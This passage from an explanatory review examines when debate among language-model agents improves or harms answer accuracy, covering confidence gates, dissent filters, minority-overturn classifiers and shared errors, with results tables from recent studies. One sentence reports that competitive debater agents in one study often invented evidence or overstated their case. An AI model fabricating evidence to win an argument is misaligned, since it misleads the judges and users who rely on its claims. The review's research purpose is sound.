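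Results also vary between tasks that look alike. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had three copies of one model debate whether evidence supported a claim. Across six sets of questions, they scored between 8.5 points higher and 4.4 points lower than a single agent. Two sets showed a reliable gain, one a reliable loss, and three were inconclusive. The single agent was a different variant of the model, so these differences don't isolate the effect of debate. Even so, they show why an average over a few benchmarks is a poor guide to the result on another.

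Debate also probably helps more on tasks like logic puzzles, where agents can check one another's steps, than on fact-checking. In Ji's fact-checking study, all three agents had the same evidence from the start, and second-round arguments added little new content.

The main theoretical disagreement is about whether right arguments persuade more than wrong ones. Suppose the earlier agent with counts of 4 and 1 reads four right responses and one wrong one. If a wrong response adds half as much to the counts as a right one, the agent's chance of being right rises from 80% to 84%. If it adds twice as much, the chance falls to 73%. Debate can therefore help, harm or make no difference, even when the first answers are equally good.

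As Yoa and colleagues summarise it, a theorem by Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) shows that, under certain conditions, debate is more likely to produce the right answer than a vote on the first responses. The theorem uses the same framework of hidden concepts as Estornell and Liu. One of its conditions is that at least one first response is a *correct seed*, meaning that it fits the true concept better than any other concept.

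A correct initial answer isn't enough, because the argument for it still has to outweigh the wrong answers. A clear proof may do so, but a correct date given without support probably won't. When all the agents share an error, usually none of them starts with the correct answer.

Yoa and colleagues point out that this theorem and the martingale theorem are compatible because they make different assumptions. The martingale theorem assumes that every answer has the same weight, while the other covers cases where a correct answer has enough extra weight to change the result. A user can't determine from either theorem which case applies to a particular question.

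Experiments on persuasion give mixed evidence. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters argued before a judge about questions on a text, and arguing for the right answer was easier than arguing for a wrong one. Chen and colleagues got less favourable results in error detection. Competitive debaters often invented evidence or overstated their case, and consensus-seeking agents settled disagreements largely regardless of which side was right. That last result is close to what the counting model predicts.

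Stronger models seem better at recognising a good argument. In the logic puzzles, agents that started in a correct majority kept the right answer more than 97% of the time, whichever model they used. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer 34.4% of the time and GPT-5 mini 30.0%, but the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent in one group did so only 3.6% of the time. If each model loses 3% of its right answers, the break-even formula from earlier implies that debate raises accuracy for the two stronger models as long as fewer than about 91% of their answers start out right. For Flash-Lite, the threshold is about 55%.

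These thresholds are rough, because the rates come from one kind of puzzle and only from agents in a majority, but they suggest that losses measured on small models may overstate the harm for better ones. The strongest models in the studies that report gains are GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the full DeepSeek-R1. All three are well behind the best models of 2026, so those studies don't show whether debate still improves on a vote among much more capable agents.

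## Can one procedure prevent both failures?

Most remedies tested so far address only one of the two failures. Researchers try to protect right answers by challenging them less, for example by skipping the debate, and try to uncover shared errors by exposing agents to more disagreement. Some designs try to do both, but none of the tests below shows that one procedure prevents both failures.

### Skipping debate when the first answer looks safe

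In the argument-relation study described earlier, debate helped where the first answer was uncertain and did slightly more harm than good elsewhere. *Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar confidence gate to ordinary questions. One agent answers, and a program averages the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in its response. If these probabilities are unavailable, the program uses a confidence score generated by the model instead. If the score is above a threshold, the answer is final. Otherwise two more agents answer, all three revise after reading the others' responses and confidence scores, and a vote determines the final answer.

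The researchers compared this with a vote on nine answers and with an ordinary debate that always used six calls to the model. MUSR has 756 questions about short stories such as murder mysteries, and the StrategyQA sample has 229 questions. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test and model | Alone | Vote, 9 calls | Debate, 6 calls | Gated debate | Average calls with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
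| MUSR, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 | 44.7 | 44.6 | 45.5 | 1.50 |
| MUSR, Ministral-8B | 51.1 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 53.7 | 1.48 |
| MUSR, GPT-4o-mini | 55.8 | 55.9 | 57.3 | 57.1 | 1.80 |
| MUSR, Llama-3.3-70B | 56.3 | 58.2 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 1.02 |
| MUSR, Qwen2.5-72B | 57.8 | 58.3 | 58.7 | 59.4 | 1.28 |
| StrategyQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 68.6 | 70.1 | 71.2 | 2.53 |
| StrategyQA, Ministral-8B | 67.7 | 68.1 | 70.7 | 68.1 | 3.16 |
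| StrategyQA, GPT-4o-mini | 78.2 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 80.8 | 1.92 |
| StrategyQA, Llama-3.3-70B | 80.4 | 80.8 | 80.4 | 82.5 | 1.07 |
| StrategyQA, Qwen2.5-72B | 78.4 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 77.7 | 2.64 |

The gated debate beat the vote in eight of ten comparisons and used far fewer calls. But the vote may have been unusually weak. Eo and colleagues report running their experiments at a temperature of zero, and at that setting nine answers from one model differ little, so a vote among them can't improve accuracy much.

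Debate also can't explain all of the gains. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 1.02 calls per question on MUSR, so it debated only about three of the 756 questions, yet it got about eleven more right than the single agent. Different prompts for the first answer are a more likely cause. On StrategyQA, Llama-3.1-8B got one more question right with the gate than without any debate. The researchers also seem to have chosen that model's threshold using the test questions, because their published scores for the candidate thresholds can be recomputed from the test results.

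A more direct test added the gate to the ordinary debate procedure on StrategyQA. With the gate, Llama-3.3-70B got seven more questions right and Qwen2.5-72B got one fewer. So the gate clearly saves compute, but the evidence that it protects right answers is weak.

Yoa and colleagues combine a gate with an objector in their system, LASE. A leader answers first, and the gate checks only the probabilities within the final answer. If any token there had a low probability, or if the model's probabilities were widely spread over alternatives, a "devil's advocate" attacks the solution and the leader revises it. If the leader is still uncertain, another agent offers hints, followed by an "expert". These agents may not give their own answers, so they can't outvote the leader.

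On the three mathematics tests covered earlier, LASE scored between 0 and 2.2 points higher than a vote on seven answers while using 15–25% of the tokens. The researchers also ran LASE five times per question with Gemini 2.0 Flash and took a vote. This scored 88.0% on MATH-500 with 5,400 tokens per question, against 86.4% for the ordinary vote with 5,200. No other remedy in this section was compared with a vote that used such a similar number of tokens. The difference is eight questions out of 500, which could be due to chance.

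Yoa and colleagues also offer a theorem, which says that

$$\text{accuracy of LASE} \ge \text{accuracy of the leader alone} + u\,\rho\,\delta.$$

Here $u$ is the share of questions that the gate sends to other agents, $\rho$ is the chance that one of those agents contributes a response that points to the right answer, and $\delta$ is how much such a response raises the leader's accuracy. With $u = 0.2$, $\rho = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the gain is at least two percentage points. But the proof assumes that the exchange doesn't lower accuracy when no agent contributes such a response. That assumption could fail when an agent raises a misleading objection to a right answer, so the theorem doesn't show that LASE prevents unwarranted doubt.

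The gate also lets confident errors through. Yoa and colleagues checked 2,000 answers to MATH-500 problems from Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. When the lowest token probability in the answer was at least 0.99, 14.5% of the answers were wrong, compared with 49.1% when it was below 0.50. This probability is a useful but very imperfect signal of whether an answer is right, though the scoring may have marked some right answers wrong.

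The researchers deliberately leave the confident errors uncorrected. They say, without giving figures, that a confident model resists feedback and that the other agents, which are copies of it, often agree with its mistake.

### Can agreement show that an answer is safe?

A system could also use agreement between agents to decide when to stop the debate. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) tests this with GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are much stronger than most of the models in earlier debate experiments. After each round, Claude Opus 4.6 also acts as a judge and scores the agents' agreement from 0 to 1.

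Let $s_r$ be the score in round $r$, and let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the distributions of scores in debates that end right and wrong. The rule adds up the evidence over $R$ rounds:

$$\Lambda_R = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \log \frac{f_1(s_r)}{f_0(s_r)}.$$

It stops when $\Lambda_R$ reaches 2.94 or −2.94, or after eight rounds. The value 2.94 is $\log(0.95/0.05)$, which corresponds to a target error rate of 5% in each direction.

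On GSM8K, the average score was 0.85 in debates that ended in a right answer and 0.38 in those that ended in a wrong one. The rule stopped the debate after the first answers on 98% of the 200 questions, and it reached 97.0% accuracy with about four calls per question. A vote on three first answers reached 99.0% with three calls. The two methods are almost identical when the rule stops that early, so the 2-point gap is probably due to chance.

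On MMLU, the agreement score averaged 0.93 in debates that ended with the right answer and 0.95 in those that ended with a wrong one, so it didn't help to tell right answers from wrong ones. Under the rule, debates ran to the eight-round limit on nearly every question. The rule scored 94.2% with 32 calls, while the three-answer vote scored 94.4%.

These score distributions come from only 40 questions per test. At the reported accuracies, about two of the MMLU debates and perhaps one or none of the GSM8K debates would have ended in a wrong answer, so the contrast between the two tests may not appear in a larger sample. Still, the MMLU result is what one would expect if strong models share errors, and a gate that accepted any unanimous answer would accept those errors too.

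### Keeping dissent in the exchange

Estornell and Liu made three changes to reduce the influence of a wrong majority. *Diversity pruning* passes on only the responses that differ most in meaning. *Quality pruning* passes on only the responses closest in meaning to the question. Both methods compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. In *misconception refutation*, a language model lists the errors in a response, refutes them and writes a corrected version for the next round.

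With all three changes, accuracy was higher than in ordinary debate in 24 of 28 comparisons, equal in three and lower in one. Six copies of GPT-3.5 improved from 74% to 79% on MMLU and from 63% to 69% on TruthfulQA. Refutation adds several calls per response, so extra compute may explain part of the gain. Estornell and Liu say some of the changes can do harm when used alone.

The advantage over ordinary debate was largest when the first responses were most similar. This is encouraging because the gain must come from questions the group would otherwise have got wrong. Refutation probably accounts for most of the gain, since pruning near-identical responses leaves near-identical responses. But the refuting model also looks for errors in right answers, and the main results don't show how many of those it made wrong.

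Diversity pruning has a similar problem. The theorem supporting it covers groups in which at least half the agents share a misconception. If most of the agents are right, pruning can remove right responses and make the wrong one more prominent.

The formula for weighing responses shows the tradeoff in filtering them. Suppose an agent with no view of its own reads four responses, each of which doubles the odds of the answer it supports. If three are right and one is wrong, the agent gives the right answer a probability of 80%. If a filter keeps one response from each side, that falls to 50%. When three are wrong and one is right, the same filter raises the probability from 20% to 50%. The loss and the gain are both 30 points, so where most majorities are right, the filter lowers accuracy unless the right arguments are also the stronger ones.

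*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless reports gains from this kind of filter. After each round, a language model picks the agents whose responses disagree most with one another and with the majority. The system passes on those responses unchanged, along with an uncertainty score for each and the result of the last vote. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks for groups of four agents.

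| Model | Vote on first answers | Ordinary debate | Filtered debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 | 68.9 | 71.1 |

Filtered debate scored highest for every model, but the comparison favours it. The vote used four answers, while the debate used several more responses per question plus the filter. The researchers also reported the better of two debate rounds, which a user couldn't pick without knowing the right answers.

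It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from preserving disagreement. On arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B scored 46.3% in ordinary debate and 79.7% with the filter. When the filter kept *similar* answers instead, the model still scored 73.0%, a difference within the margin of error. Most of the improvement may therefore come from shorter prompts or the added information. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, the filter removed very little, keeping an average of 3.7 of 4 responses.

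### Overturning the majority afterwards

In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) change only how the system chooses the final answer after the debate. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks for two rounds after an initial round. They ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the model in the minority was right on 175 of those, about one in four.

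The researchers trained a classifier, made up of small decision trees, to predict when the lone agent is right. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as how often agents changed position, who endorsed whom and whether the minority offered new arguments. Eight of these features come from GPT-4o, which rates the arguments without seeing the correct answer. The system overturns the majority only if the predicted probability that the lone agent is right is above a threshold. The threshold has to leave at least 95% of correct majority decisions in place.

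The classifier overturned 39 wrong majorities and 9 right ones, which raised accuracy by 1.7 points from 74.3%. When GPT-4o read the debates and picked the winner itself, it corrected 70 wrong majorities but overturned 94 right ones, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

The gain may be somewhat smaller in practice, because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they then scored. With the best single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points. Results also varied by task. All 11 reversals were right on GSM8K, while three were right and two were wrong on CommonSenseQA. The baseline was a vote taken *after* debate, so the experiment doesn't show whether the whole system beats a plain vote on first answers, let alone a plain vote that uses the same amount of compute.

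### Errors that every agent makes

The classifier works only when the agents disagree, and a filter can help only if at least one response is right. Even a perfect version of He and colleagues' classifier would have left 15.7% of the questions wrong, because none of the agents' final answers to them was right. That share is larger than the 10% on which the lone agent was right, even though the three models came from different developers.

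Mixing models can bring a right answer into the group, but different models share many errors, and a weak member can lower the group's accuracy. Even with all three of Estornell and Liu's changes, 11 of 12 mixed groups scored below six copies of the better model in the pair. The exception was GPT-3.5 with Mistral on BoolQ, which scored 87% against 85%.

Kim and Torr try to produce different views inside a single model. They target errors caused by slanted wording, as in the MSG question described earlier. They take pairs of prompts that lean in opposite directions and measure the average difference $v$ in the model's internal activity. While the model writes its answer, they shift that activity $h$ by a chosen amount:

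$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v.$$

The right size and sign of $\alpha$ depend on the question and aren't known in advance, so Kim and Torr's method, MoLaCE, runs the model with several values and combines the predictions with different weights. They report that it matches or beats debate among copies of one model with a fraction of the compute. No agent reads another's answer, so a persuasive wrong answer can't lead an agent to abandon a right one. The method can counter bias from a question's wording, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

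Documents or search tools can supply such a fact. Retrieval helped in Pitre and colleagues' experiments, but the gain reflects the documents more than the debate. Repeating the same evidence in every round didn't make the verdicts more accurate in Shin's test. A system that searches only when the agents are unsure would again miss the errors they make confidently.

### Why the remedies conflict

Suppose a group of agents answers 1,000 questions. They all agree on the right answer to 900, all agree on a wrong answer to 40, and disagree on the other 60. If a vote gets 40 of those 60 right, the group scores 94%.

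A gate that skips debate whenever the agents agree protects all 900 right answers but leaves all 40 shared errors in place. Even if debate resolved every disagreement correctly, the group would score only 96%.

An assigned objector could also challenge the unanimous answers. If it overturns 2% of the 900 right answers, the group loses 18. To break even on the unanimous questions, the objector has to repair 18 of the 40 wrong answers, or 45%. By the earlier break-even formula, it helps only if its repair rate is more than 900/40 = 22.5 times its loss rate. If it overturns more than about 4.4% of the right answers, it does net harm even if it repairs every shared error.

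Saadat and Nemzer's challenge experiments suggest how demanding this is. Even if the group in the example changed its answers at the same rates as Gemini 3 Pro, their steadiest model, it would lose about eleven right answers after mild doubt and correct nine wrong ones. After a flat contradiction, it would lose about 75 and correct 14. These rates come from a single model's answers, however. In a unanimous group, right answers may be harder to overturn and wrong ones harder to correct, so the true balance could be better or worse than these estimates.

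The conflict would be much milder if a system could identify which unanimous answers are suspect. Suppose some signal flags half of the 40 shared errors and only 5% of the 900 right answers. The objector then reviews 20 wrong answers and 45 right ones. If it overturns 2% of the right ones, it loses about one right answer, and correcting one of the 20 wrong answers would make up for that. The flagged right answers may well be easier to overturn, but even if the objector overturned 20% of them, correcting nine of the 20 wrong answers would make up for the loss.

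It isn't clear that any signal can show when a unanimous group is wrong. In a mathematics test by Yoa and colleagues, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers to some extent, but they measured this on single answers, not unanimous groups. Morandi's agreement score didn't separate right from wrong debates on MMLU at all. The classifier from He and colleagues relies on how agents behave when they disagree, so it may have little information to use when they agree.

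None of the tests of these remedies reports both how often a unanimous right answer becomes wrong and how often a unanimous wrong answer becomes right. Eo and colleagues come closest, because they sort changed answers by whether the change was a correction. With a stricter threshold on StrategyQA, 87% of Llama-3.3-70B's changes were corrections under the gated procedure, compared with 40% in ordinary debate. In their mixed group, however, 53% were corrections under the gated procedure, compared with 69% in ordinary debate. Their gate also uses one agent's answer, so these figures don't show what happens to a group that already agrees.

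LASE is the closest to the combined design, since its objector sees only the answers that the gate flags. With GPT-4.1-mini on MATH-500, one threshold sent 22.6% of the problems to the objector and raised accuracy from 73.0% to 74.2%, a net gain of six answers from about 113 challenged. A stricter threshold sent 42.8% and reached 75.1%. Challenging nearly twice as many answers therefore didn't visibly reduce accuracy, although a gap this small could be chance. Yoa and colleagues report only the net result, so the objector may have made the leader change some right answers to wrong ones.
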